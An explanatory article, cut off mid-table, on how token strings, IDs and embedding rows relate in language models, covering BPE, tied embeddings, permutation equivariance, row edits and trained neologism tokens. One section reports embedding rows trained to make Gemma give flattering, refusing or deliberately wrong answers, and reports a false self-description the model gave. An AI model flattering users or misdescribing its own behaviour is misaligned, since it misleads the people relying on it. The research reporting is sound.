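# Renaming Tokens and Editing Embeddings: What Happens to a Language Model's Learned Associations

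## A token's string, number and vector

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text follows a given passage. These pieces, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and sometimes single bytes. Each token has a readable string, such as " her", a number called its token ID, and a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that the network learned in training. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts input text into IDs and output IDs back into text. The network calculates with the vectors and never receives the strings.

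People use "the token 'dog'" to mean the string, the number or the vector. This is usually harmless, but the distinction matters when someone wants to rename a token. Suppose a model has learned that dogs bark. If someone changes the string, changes the vector or writes a different word in the text, does the association with barking carry over?

### One sentence through GPT-2

GPT-2 is a convenient example. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) as a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text. The smallest version has 124,439,808 learned numbers, which is tiny by current standards, but it processes text in broadly the same way as much larger models. Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, prints its internal values.

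The tokenizer splits "This weekend I plan to" into five tokens, and another notebook from Calvin University lists their IDs as 770, 5041, 314, 1410 and 284. A token includes the space before its word, so 284 stands for " to". The notebook's settings also put a space before the first word, so 770 stands for " This". Without that space, "This" has the ID 1212, as Sebastian Raschka's *bpe from scratch* shows with the text "This is some text". The word "This" therefore has two strings, two IDs and two vectors.

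GPT-2 then uses each token's ID to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix, E. The table has 50,257 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and each row contains 768 numbers. ID 770 selects row 770, and ID 5041 selects row 5041. The ID only identifies a row, so rows 770 and 771 need not have anything in common. GPT-2 adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence to each selected row, then passes the sums through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately.

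Out of the last layer, at the last position, comes a vector h, again of 768 numbers. The network scores every entry in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of h with that entry's output vector: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities. With U_j for the output vector of token j,

P(j) = exp(h · U_j) / Σ_k exp(h · U_k)

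Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* uses this same sentence as an example. ID 467 has the highest probability there, at 5.79%, ahead of " take" at 5.31% and " attend" at 3.86%. If the program picks 467, the tokenizer looks up its string, " go", and a person reads "This weekend I plan to go". The program appends 467 to the list of IDs and runs the whole calculation again.

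### Merge rules, and strings that no text produces

The 50,257 entries come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this compression technique to split words. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 models also use BPE.

Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives a small example in which the training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The most frequent pair is "u" and "g", which occurs 20 times, so the first merge rule creates "ug". The next merges are "u" and "n", which occur together 16 times and form "un", and then "h" and "ug", which occur together 15 times and form "hug". Each rule adds one entry to the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the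 256 possible byte values instead of letters. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker bring its vocabulary to 50,257 entries.

The tokenizer splits a new word into its smallest units, then applies its merge rules in the order it learned them. For example, "bug" becomes "b" and "ug". Because the tokenizer only applies merges and doesn't search its table for the longest matching string, the table can contain a string that no sequence of merges produces.

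*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer that splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" to its vocabulary has no effect, because the old merges still produce the old pieces. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) calls this the merge ordering problem and gives the Ukrainian string "країн" (a form of the word for "countries") as an example. A Ukrainian tokenizer builds it from "краї" and "н", but the GPT-OSS and Nemotron tokenizers join "ї" and "н" earlier, which leaves "кра" and "їн". Because "краї" and "н" never appear as a pair, copying the Ukrainian merge rule into these tokenizers adds a token that they never produce.

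Purason and colleagues use a quick test for such entries, running each token's own string through the tokenizer. If the result is anything other than that single token, no text can produce it by merging, because any sequence of merges that would build the token inside a longer text would also build it in isolation. They tried the test on four tokenizers after extending them in the common way, by training a new tokenizer on the new language and appending the entries the old one lacked. Averaged over 70 languages, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the added tokens failed, depending on the tokenizer and the number of tokens added. Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, first check whether a whole chunk of text matches an entry and skip the merges if it does, so an entry can fail the test and still occur.

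The tokenizer can produce other strings but hardly ever does. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which was always merged into "safeguard" in their training text. If a network has a row for an entry like that, the row gets almost nothing to learn from during training. This is one source of glitch tokens, which are entries that make models fail in odd ways.

Each tokenizer has its own numbering, just as it has its own way of splitting text. When Didenko retrained a tokenizer from scratch with the same vocabulary size, effectively no entry kept its old ID. ID 607 stands for " her" in GPT-2, but very likely stands for something unrelated in a model with a different tokenizer.

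### Input rows and output rows

Each token has an input row in the matrix E, which the network receives when the token occurs in the text, and an output row in the matrix U, which the network uses to score the token as a candidate for the next position. In GPT-2 the two rows are the same vector, an arrangement called tied embeddings. A number-by-number comparison of the two matrices in the Calvin notebook shows no difference. Press and Wolf recommended tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) because it improved the predictions of several models. Tying also saves space. GPT-2's single table holds about 38.6 million numbers, about 31% of the network's parameters, and an untied GPT-2 would need a second table of the same size.

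Larger models mostly keep their input and output embeddings separate. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, cite the Qwen3 family, in which models of up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings and those from 8 billion up do not. OLMo 2 and 3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are also untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium-sized models that still tie them.

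When training can set a token's input and output rows separately, they end up quite different. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's input and output vectors in several untied models and finds them largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 across tokens in an untied version of OLMo-1B, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. That figure somewhat understates the similarity between the tables, since two tables can hold the same arrangement of points in different orientations. The best rotation of one table onto the other raised the average to 0.44, and the best linear map of any kind raised it to 0.57. The two tables therefore share some structure, but neither is just a rotated or linearly transformed copy of the other.

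A tied table is used for both input and output, but it seems to resemble an output table more. After linear alignment, the table in the tied version of OLMo-1B had an average similarity of 0.72 with the untied version's output rows and 0.53 with its input rows. In an untied model, an edit can change what the network receives for " her" without directly changing how it scores " her" as the next word, while in GPT-2, which is tied, the same edit changes both.

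### Measuring an association

An association here is a measurable tendency to link a token with facts, words or behaviour, such as a higher probability of "barks" after "dog". The simplest measure is −log P(token | context), which is also used in training and is often called surprise. GPT-2 gives "be" a probability of 0.964 after "To be or not to", a surprise of 0.04. The surprise for " go" after "This weekend I plan to" is 2.85.

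But a single surprise value is weak evidence of what a model has learned about dogs, because the grammar and frequency of " barks" can also affect it. A better measure is the difference between the surprise at " barks" after "The dog" and the surprise after a control such as "The piano". A researcher can repeat this measurement after changing a string or a vector. If a change to the tokenizer splits " barks" into two tokens, the surprise of the word is the sum of the surprise at each token.

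Some associations can be found in the table without running the network. A Calvin University notebook takes the dot product of row 607 with every row in GPT-2's table, and the five highest scores go to " her", " hers", " herself", "Her" and " she". For " Alice", the third-highest score goes to " Wonderland", just ahead of " Ellen". The method is crude. According to the notebook, a vector can score high merely because it is long. The method also leaves out the 12 layers, which hold more than two thirds of GPT-2's parameters, so an association missing from the table may still be robust in the model's predictions.

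### Three operations called renaming

Relabelling changes token strings in the tokenizer's table but none of the network's weights. Suppose someone changes the string for ID 607 from " her" to " zorp". If the merge rules can produce the new string, " zorp" in the input will select row 607 of the embedding matrix. Whenever the network picks 607, " zorp" will appear in the output.

A row edit changes, swaps, adds or deletes input or output rows and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For example, someone could copy the input row for " his" over row 607. The tokenizer would still turn " her" into 607, but the network would receive the vector for " his".

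Renaming in the text replaces a word in the input with another word for the same thing, without changing the tokenizer or any weights. For example, a prompt might explain that a "zorp" is a dog and then talk about zorps. The token IDs for "zorp" select different embedding rows than the ID for "dog" does, so any link to barking has to come from the surrounding words.

Real projects often combine these operations. Replacing a model's whole vocabulary means relabelling tokens and editing rows on a large scale, usually followed by more training. A pure reshuffle changes only the token IDs, so every string keeps its vector. The symmetry that governs it is called permutation equivariance.

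### What it means for embeddings to be stable

"Stable", like "renaming", is ambiguous. When applied to editing, it can mean that overwriting one row leaves everything else unchanged. The other rows keep their numbers as long as nobody trains the network further. But the model's behaviour with those other tokens may still change, because the layers combine all the vectors in a text.

Further training, however, can move any row. Lopardo and colleagues found that after the first 20,000 training steps of the untied OLMo-1B, the input rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, while the output rows had dropped to 0.56. Those rows started out untrained, so the figures describe early training and can't be applied to a finished model that someone trains a little more.

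The same token's vectors in two separately trained models can look unrelated and still have similar relations to their neighbours. Between the vectors of the tied OLMo-1B and the output rows of the untied one, the raw cosine similarity was 0.014, but a linear map raised it to 0.72. Coordinates and relations therefore evidently need separate measurements. The two models also differ in tying and in the version of the training data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from chance alone.

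We still need to find out how the surprisal of " barks" after "The dog" changes when we relabel a token, edit an embedding row or use a new name in the text. We also need to find out whether a vector's relations to other vectors move when the vector does.

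## What the mathematics says about renaming

A token's ID is an arbitrary number, so renumbering a model's whole vocabulary changes nothing that matters, as long as the rows of both embedding tables move with the IDs. This property is called permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and has no other effect. It holds exactly, for any text and any trained weights, and it also determines what happens when someone exchanges the strings of two tokens.

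### Renumbering the vocabulary

Let π be a permutation of the token IDs, a rule that gives every old ID a new one and never uses a new ID twice. Build a second model from the first by moving each row to its new number:

E′_π(i) = E_i and U′_π(i) = U_i

All other weights stay as they are. Where the first model reads the IDs t_1, …, t_n, the second reads π(t_1), …, π(t_n).

At a position with the ID π(t), the second model fetches row π(t) of E′. That row is row t of E, so both models start from the same vector. The position vector depends only on the place in the sequence, so it is the same too. The attention and feed-forward layers have the same weights in both models and now receive the same numbers. They never receive an ID, so they return the same final vector h. The score of entry π(j) is h · U′_π(j), which equals h · U_j, and the softmax denominator adds up the same exponentials in a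 different order. Therefore

P′(π(j) | π(t_1), …, π(t_n)) = P(j | t_1, …, t_n)

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so renaming the tokens doesn't change it either. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can be renamed in 50,257 factorial ways, a number with more than 214,000 digits, and all the resulting versions of the model make the same predictions.

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states this result as a lemma, on the explicit condition that the attention and feed-forward blocks are "token-id agnostic". The printed formula multiplies the output matrix on the wrong side for a table with one row per token, but the lemma is right. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) give a full layer-by-layer proof in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. They cover a larger family of changes that leave a transformer's function intact,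 such as reordering its hidden neurons or its attention heads. In their theorem, the function is unchanged, but the last line of the proof has the output probabilities in permuted order, so "unchanged" has to mean "unchanged up to the renumbering". When the vocabulary permutation is the only change, their proof reduces to the one above.

Renumbering leaves the probabilities mathematically unchanged, but a program can still behave a little differently. Computers round sums, so adding the exponentials in a different order may change the last digits. A sampler that goes through the vocabulary in ID order may pick a different token with the same random seed. Any code that checks for a particular ID, such as that of the end-of-text marker, needs the new number.

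Training doesn't depend on the numbering either. If π is applied to both the starting rows and the training data, the two models have the same loss, and row π(i) in one gets the same gradient as row i in the other. Each update then keeps the rows matched, provided that the optimiser treats all rows alike. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer: when neither the task nor the starting weights distinguish between labels, training doesn't introduce a distinction. Real training runs don't meet these conditions, because the starting rows are random and English words differ in how they are used.

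The theorem holds only if the embedding rows move with the token IDs. Renumbering only the text makes an ordinary model look up the wrong vectors. Models of the kind in *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) don't have this problem because they have no fixed vectors and instead draw a new random vector for each token in every training sequence.

### Exchanging two strings

Suppose someone swaps the strings "cat" and "dog" in the tokenizer's table and leaves the weights unchanged. The word "dog" in a text now selects the old cat ID, so the network receives the old cat vector. On the output side, the network now computes the probability of "dog" from the old cat output row.

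Swapping the "dog" and "cat" rows in both the embedding matrix E and the output matrix U has the same effect as swapping the two strings in the token table. After the row swap, the word "dog" still selects the dog ID, but that ID's rows in E and U now hold the old cat vectors. With either edit, "dog" has the cat vectors for both input and output, "cat" has the dog vectors, and every other word keeps its own. The two edited models therefore assign the same probability to every text.

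This also follows from the theorem. If we renumber the model with exchanged strings using the permutation that swaps the two IDs, the strings return to their original IDs and the rows end up exchanged.

Exchanging the strings "dog" and "cat" changes nothing in the network, so the old dog vector keeps its association with barking. But a person who types "dog" now gets the predictions the model used to make for "cat".

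### A vocabulary of four tokens

A model small enough to calculate by hand illustrates this. It has four tokens, "cat", "dog", "meows" and "barks", with vectors of two numbers. The input row for "cat" is (1,0) and the one for "dog" is (0,1). The output row for "meows" is (2,0), the one for "barks" is (0,2), and those for "cat" and "dog" are both (0,0). The network passes the last token's vector through unchanged, so h is that token's input row.

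After "dog", h is (0,1). The score for "barks" is 0 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, and the other three scores are 0. The exponentials are 7.389 for "barks" and 1 for each of the others, which add up to 10.389. So "barks" has a probability of 7.389 / 10.389 = 0.711, and "meows", "cat" and "dog" have 0.096 each.

If we swap only the input rows of "cat" and "dog", h after "dog" becomes (1,0). "Meows" then scores 2 and has probability 0.711, while the probability of "barks" drops to 0.096.

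| Change to the model | "barks" after "dog" | "meows" after "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.096 |
| Exchange the input rows of "cat" and "dog" | 0.096 | 0.711 |
| Exchange the strings "cat" and "dog" | 0.096 | 0.711 |
| Exchange both the rows and the strings | 0.711 | 0.096 |

Swapping only the input rows has the same effect here as swapping the strings, because "cat" and "dog" happen to have identical output rows. In a real untied model, their output rows differ, so an exact match requires swapping those too.

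The exchange reverses the sign of the association measure from the previous section. Before the exchange, the surprise at "barks" is 0.34 after "dog" and 2.34 after the control "cat", a difference of 2 in favour of "dog". Afterwards, the difference is still 2 but favours "cat".

Different numbers in the vectors can produce the same probabilities. Swapping the two coordinates in every row of both tables, for example, turns "dog" into (1,0) and "barks" into (2,0) but leaves every probability unchanged. This is a simple case of the rotations that complicate comparisons between separately trained models.

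### How far one edited row reaches

Most edits are less tidy than an exchange of rows. If someone overwrites a single row in an untied model and changes nothing else, the effects depend heavily on whether that row is in the input or output embedding table.

If a token doesn't occur in the context, editing its input row leaves every vector, score and probability the network computes unchanged, because the network never fetches that row. If the token does occur, the edit can change only the predictions from that token onwards, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

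An edited output row can matter everywhere, because the model scores the whole vocabulary at every position. If the edit adds δ to token a's output row, a's score changes by s = h · δ. Every other token j then has the probability

P′(j) = P(j) / (1 − P(a) + P(a) exp(s))

The divisor is the same for all the other tokens, so their probabilities rise or fall together and their ratios don't change. In the four-token model, changing the output row of "cat" from (0,0) to (0,2) raises its score after "dog" from 0 to 2. The probability of "barks" after "dog" falls from 0.711 to 0.440, although neither "barks" nor "dog" was edited and "cat" does not appear in the context. The probability of "meows" falls from 0.096 to 0.060, and "barks" is still about 7.4 times as likely as "meows".

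After "cat", h is at right angles to the edit and nothing changes, so the difference in surprise at "barks" between the two contexts shrinks from 2.00 to 1.52. The edit has only given "barks" a new competitor, but the smaller difference could be mistaken for a weaker link between dogs and barking. Comparing "barks" with "meows" within the same context avoids this problem, as long as the edit doesn't change either word's output row.

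A modest change in score can do only limited damage. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that when a single score moves by s, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is at most s²/4. For the edit to "cat", the bound is 1, and the actual divergence after "dog" is 0.29.

That bound doesn't apply to a new vocabulary entry, which has no old score to stay close to. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the smallest GPT-2, giving each a row of small random numbers. He then prompted the model with "Dogs are great because they are", and it produced "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again.

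The softmax explains this. If Z is the old denominator and e the new output row, every old probability is multiplied by 1 / (1 + exp(h · e)/Z). A row of nearly zeros scores about 0, so it adds about 1 to the denominator. That would be harmless if Z were large, but in this model the old scores were often large negative numbers, which made Z tiny. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the softmax doesn't keep the scores near 0, and Hewitt suspects that they became so negative by accident during training. GPT-2 large doesn't have the problem. Setting the new row to the average of all n existing rows avoids it in any model, because the divergence is then at most log(1 + 1/n), or about 0.00002 for GPT-2's vocabulary.

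#### Tied tables

In a tied model such as GPT-2, an edit always has both effects. Copying the row for " his" over the row for " her" also gives the two words identical scores in every context. If the model used to give " her" 60% and " his" 10% in a sentence that doesn't contain " her", the edit halves the softmax denominator, so both words now get 20% and every other candidate's probability doubles.

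Exchanging two rows, however, is safer in a tied model. The input and output embeddings share the same rows, so the exchange always applies to both and is equivalent to swapping the two strings.

The same asymmetry appears in training, since a gradient measures the effect of a very small edit. Press and Wolf derived the updates for an older kind of network in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. At each step, an untied model updates only the current word's input row but every output row. The correct next word's output row moves towards h, and every other output row moves away from h in proportion to its word's predicted probability. In a tied model, each row gets the sum of its input and output updates. *AF-Muon* (2026) derives the same pattern for tied tables in general.

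This helps to explain why the tied table in OLMo-1B resembles an output table. Lopardo and colleagues could already see the resemblance in the lengths of the rows after 10,000 steps. Training has fitted each tied row largely to predicting its word, so editing that row is a poor way to change only how the network handles the word as input.

### Models that use the ID more than once

The proof assumed that the ID selects a row in E, identifies a row in U and does nothing else. This assumption is false for several recent models.

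*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small models, E2B and E4B, with per-layer embeddings, which are additional token tables inside the network. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for one such design, in which each layer has a table as large as the main one and multiplies part of its feed-forward calculation by the current token's row in that table. Renumbering tokens still works in such a model if all these tables are reordered to match.

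Renaming tokens is harder when a model hashes their IDs. In the first few layers of the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash of each token's ID selects a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, to process it. A hash is a formula that scrambles numbers, so a token with a new ID generally goes to different experts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, which hashes short sequences of IDs to find rows in very large memory tables. The simplest fix is to translate the new IDs back to the old ones before every hash.

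In these models, swapping two strings is no longer equivalent to swapping two rows in E and U. Swapping the strings gives the word "dog" everything assigned to the cat ID, including its experts and memory rows. Swapping the embedding rows instead gives "dog" the cat vectors but leaves its experts and memory unchanged.

An edit to E and U leaves the Engram tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash untouched, which could matter a great deal for facts. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set these tables to zero and tested the model on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. Accuracy fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4 to 15.6. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Much of the model's factual accuracy on rare names therefore depends on the tables. The size of the drop doesn't predict the effect of exchanging two words, which is a far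 less drastic change than zeroing every table.

Engram's design also depends indirectly on token strings. Before hashing, it merges IDs whose strings differ only in features such as capitalization or leading spaces, so "Apple" and " apple" share an entry. The map from original to merged IDs is computed in advance, so changing a string later doesn't affect it. But if someone rebuilds the map from the new strings, the renamed token may select different memory rows. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next omits this step and hashes the original IDs.

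### Strings that don't come back, and old spellings that remain

Exchanging "cat" and "dog" is easy because the tokenizer can already produce both strings. Renaming ID 607 from " her" to " zorp" is harder because no existing merge rule produces " zorp". Without new rules, the tokenizer splits " zorp" into smaller tokens that have their own embedding rows. The rule that produced " her" now refers to a string missing from the vocabulary table, as do any rules that extended " her" into longer words.

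A model with this half-finished renaming can appear to work at first. While the model generates text, the program passes ID 607 straight back to the network, so the model continues from the right vector. But if someone copies the finished text into a new prompt, the tokenizer splits " zorp" into pieces, and the network receives different vectors for the same text.

Renaming one entry also leaves the old word's other variants in the vocabulary, with their strings and vectors unchanged. GPT-2, for example, has a separate entry for "Her", and large vocabularies contain many such near-duplicates. When Cheng and colleagues merged them for Engram, a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries shrank by 23%. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same step reduces 129,280 IDs to 99,092.

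A word can also be spelled with smaller tokens, and a model can learn associations with the whole sequence. The original GPT-2 has no entry for "Frodo". Hewitt gave it the sentence "Aragorn told Frodo to mind Lothlorien", which its tokenizer splits into 12 tokens. The model continued with "for a while" and then started a new paragraph with "The Ring". This is only one sample, but it is a clear case of a model linking names to a story when none of the names has its own embedding row.

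Equivariance also does not predict the result of an inconsistent edit. For each renumbering of the vocabulary, it identifies exactly one matching change to the rows that preserves the model's behaviour. Changing the input rows but not the output rows, or overwriting one row with another, generally produces a different function, and the theorem does not estimate how different. The four-token model was easy to calculate only because its network does nothing. Suppose someone exchanges the input rows of " cat" and " dog" in an untied model with dozens of layers and gives it the text "The dog wagged its tail and". The network receives the vector trained for " cat", followed by words that fit a dog. Its next prediction depends on how the trained layers combine the two.

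## Editing, adding and deleting single vocabulary entries

Nobody seems to have published the result of swapping the input embedding rows of " cat" and " dog" in a trained transformer, though it would take only a few lines of code. The closest evidence comes from experiments that removed part of the information in existing word vectors, added noise to the vectors of particular names, trained new rows while keeping the model's other weights fixed, or deleted rows that a model had learned to rely on. These experiments suggest that a single row is often enough to trigger a behaviour, but that most of what produces the behaviour is elsewhere in the network.

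### Taking gender out of word vectors

Before transformers, many programs used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and have no layers on top. Associations in such a model are geometric; for example, "nurse" might lie closer to "she" than to "he". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove such associations from vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles.

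They subtracted the vectors in ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and looked for one direction g that accounted for most of the differences. For every word that ought to be neutral about gender, they then removed the part of its vector that lay along g and rescaled the result to length 1:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Another step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally far from every neutral word. The edit succeeded on their chosen measure. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the analogies generated from the original vectors to be gender stereotypes, compared with 6% of those from the edited vectors.

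Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked at the words' neighbours instead. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", then clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original division for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words recovered the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

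This isn't very surprising, because the edit removes one direction out of 300 and leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. Part of what tied "nurse" to women was its position among other words, and those words moved with it. Editing an association out of a transformer's embedding table has the same problem, and the transformer also has dozens of layers that may be able to rebuild the association from whatever the edit leaves behind.

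### Adding noise to a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where a transformer retrieves a fact. The method runs the same prompt three times. For example, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with " Seattle". In the first run, the researchers save all the internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", and the probability of " Seattle" drops. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one saved vector at one layer and position, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

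Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of a feed-forward or an attention step at that token, the feed-forward steps in the middle layers had a much larger effect than the attention steps. They concluded that these feed-forward steps retrieve facts about the subject, which later attention steps carry to the end of the sentence. They also rewrote individual facts by changing one feed-forward matrix in these layers, without changing the embedding table.

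Other researchers dispute that tracing shows where a model stores a fact. If it does, an edit in the layer that tracing identifies should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relation between the tracing results for a layer and the success of edits there. They could often rewrite a fact by editing layers that tracing had not identified. So a vector in layer 15 can carry the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle even if the weights of layer 15 don't store it.

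The dispute does not affect the basic measurements. Corrupting the input vectors of a name is enough to make the model lose a fact, and restoring one vector in a later layer to its uncorrupted value can recover much of that fact while the input vectors are still corrupted. This is easier to explain if the embedding row helps the layers retrieve the fact than if the row itself contains it.

But causal tracing can't predict what would happen if " cat" and " dog" exchanged rows. Noise gives the network a vector that belongs to no word, whereas the exchange would give " dog" the vector learned for " cat". The layers might then retrieve facts about cats when the text mentions a dog, but only an experiment could show whether they do.

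### Training one new row

There is much better evidence on new rows. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed teaching a model new words, or neologisms, by training nothing except their vectors. The method adds a token to the tokenizer and a row to E, then puts the new word into ordinary prompts. Each prompt comes with an answer that shows the intended meaning, y_c, and one that doesn't, y_r. With θ for all the old weights, which stay fixed, training looks for the row e that minimises the average loss:

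min over e of average L(x, y_c, y_r; θ, e)

The training signal passes back through every layer, but only e changes. The model therefore can't learn new facts or skills in its other weights. The new word can only make the existing layers behave in ways they were already capable of.

In early tests, prompts asked Google's Gemma model to ensure that its response was between 600 and 1,000 words long, with a new word in place of "ensure". Gemma never met these limits on the test prompts without the new word, but met them far more often with it. Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target within 100 guesses. The new word raised that chance considerably.

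Because the method adds an input row but no output row, the model processes a prompt without the new word exactly as it did before. A new output row would compete with every old word for probability, as the row for "Aragorn" did in GPT-2.

#### What the new words did

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with about 4 billion parameters. For each of seven concepts, they trained one row on 700 questions with three sampled answers each. Every prompt ended with "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. The row started as a copy of an existing, supposedly neutral one, either "accurate" or "single". The loss pushed up the probability of the wanted answer, both against the model's usual answer and in absolute terms. These are the results on 100 new questions:

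| Intended meaning | Measure | Without the word | With the word | Training answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | words | 787 | 54 | 90 |
| Long | words | 778 | 1,046 | 1,512 |
| One sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Full of "like" | share of all words | 0.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Flattering | score from 1 to 10 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Refusing | score from 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Wrong | score from 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

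On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers. The word for short answers produced answers even shorter than its training answers, but the word for long ones closed only 36% of the gap. When Hewitt and colleagues used a loss that simply maximised the probability of the training answers, the average fell to 70%, and the word for long answers had almost no effect.

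More specific meanings also worked. For example, one word made the model mention islands and other places in its answers to unrelated questions. The word's overall score, which also reflects fluency and helpfulness, was 1.89 out of 2, compared with 0.4 for ordinary answers.

A trained row also helped this small model more than examples in the prompt did. On five of the concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap when the prompt explained an unknown word with ten sample questions and answers, and 101% with the trained rows. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much stronger model, reached 96% from the ten examples alone, so the advantage of a trained row may shrink as models get better at picking up meanings from context.

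The words' effect depended partly on the sentence used to train them. With the familiar request, they closed 101% of the gap, but when the evaluation included other wordings of the request, the figure dropped to 75%. Prompts that combined two new words reached only 52%. Training on more varied sentences raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%, although that version also trained for about ten times as many steps. Training can evidently make a row work in one sentence without giving it a meaning that works everywhere, and testing it only in that sentence wouldn't reveal the difference.

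#### Asking the model what its new word means

The training examples showed the new words in use but never described them. Hewitt and colleagues prompted the model for descriptions and synonyms of these words, which they call self-verbalization. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma's output described such responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model's description of a new word may be a lucky guess, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. When Gemma was prompted for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as one of ten alternatives. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median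 response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

Most single-word synonyms were weak, and the one the model gave most often closed 25% of the gap on average. Longer descriptions closed 83%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote them by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into one instruction. Those answers often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues point out that Gemini may simply have noticed how often the word occurred. The 83% figure therefore probably overstates how well Gemma could describe its own words.

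Training apparently gave some rows a new use without entirely removing their old associations, since some synonyms still seem to reflect the word each row was copied from. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word that made Gemma overuse "like" began as "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect when put into a prompt. The word for long answers also began as "accurate", but it acquired sensible synonyms such as "lengthy" and "extensive".

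#### A row trained on definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, used definitions instead of examples of the behaviour. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, meaning false answers that a language model makes up, and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then trained only that token's row in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to make the rest of the text easier to predict. Earlier work they build on had trained a single vector until a frozen model reproduced a whole passage from it, token by token. Using 20 different paragraphs makes it harder to memorise any one of them in the row, so training has to find a vector that helps predict all of them.

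They tested the row on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually require combining several facts, and gave the model no sources. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, they told the model either to generate the new token's concept or not to. Another model sorted the answers, and its labels agreed well with human judgements on a sample of 100.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among answers attempted |
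|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Avoid the new token's concept | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
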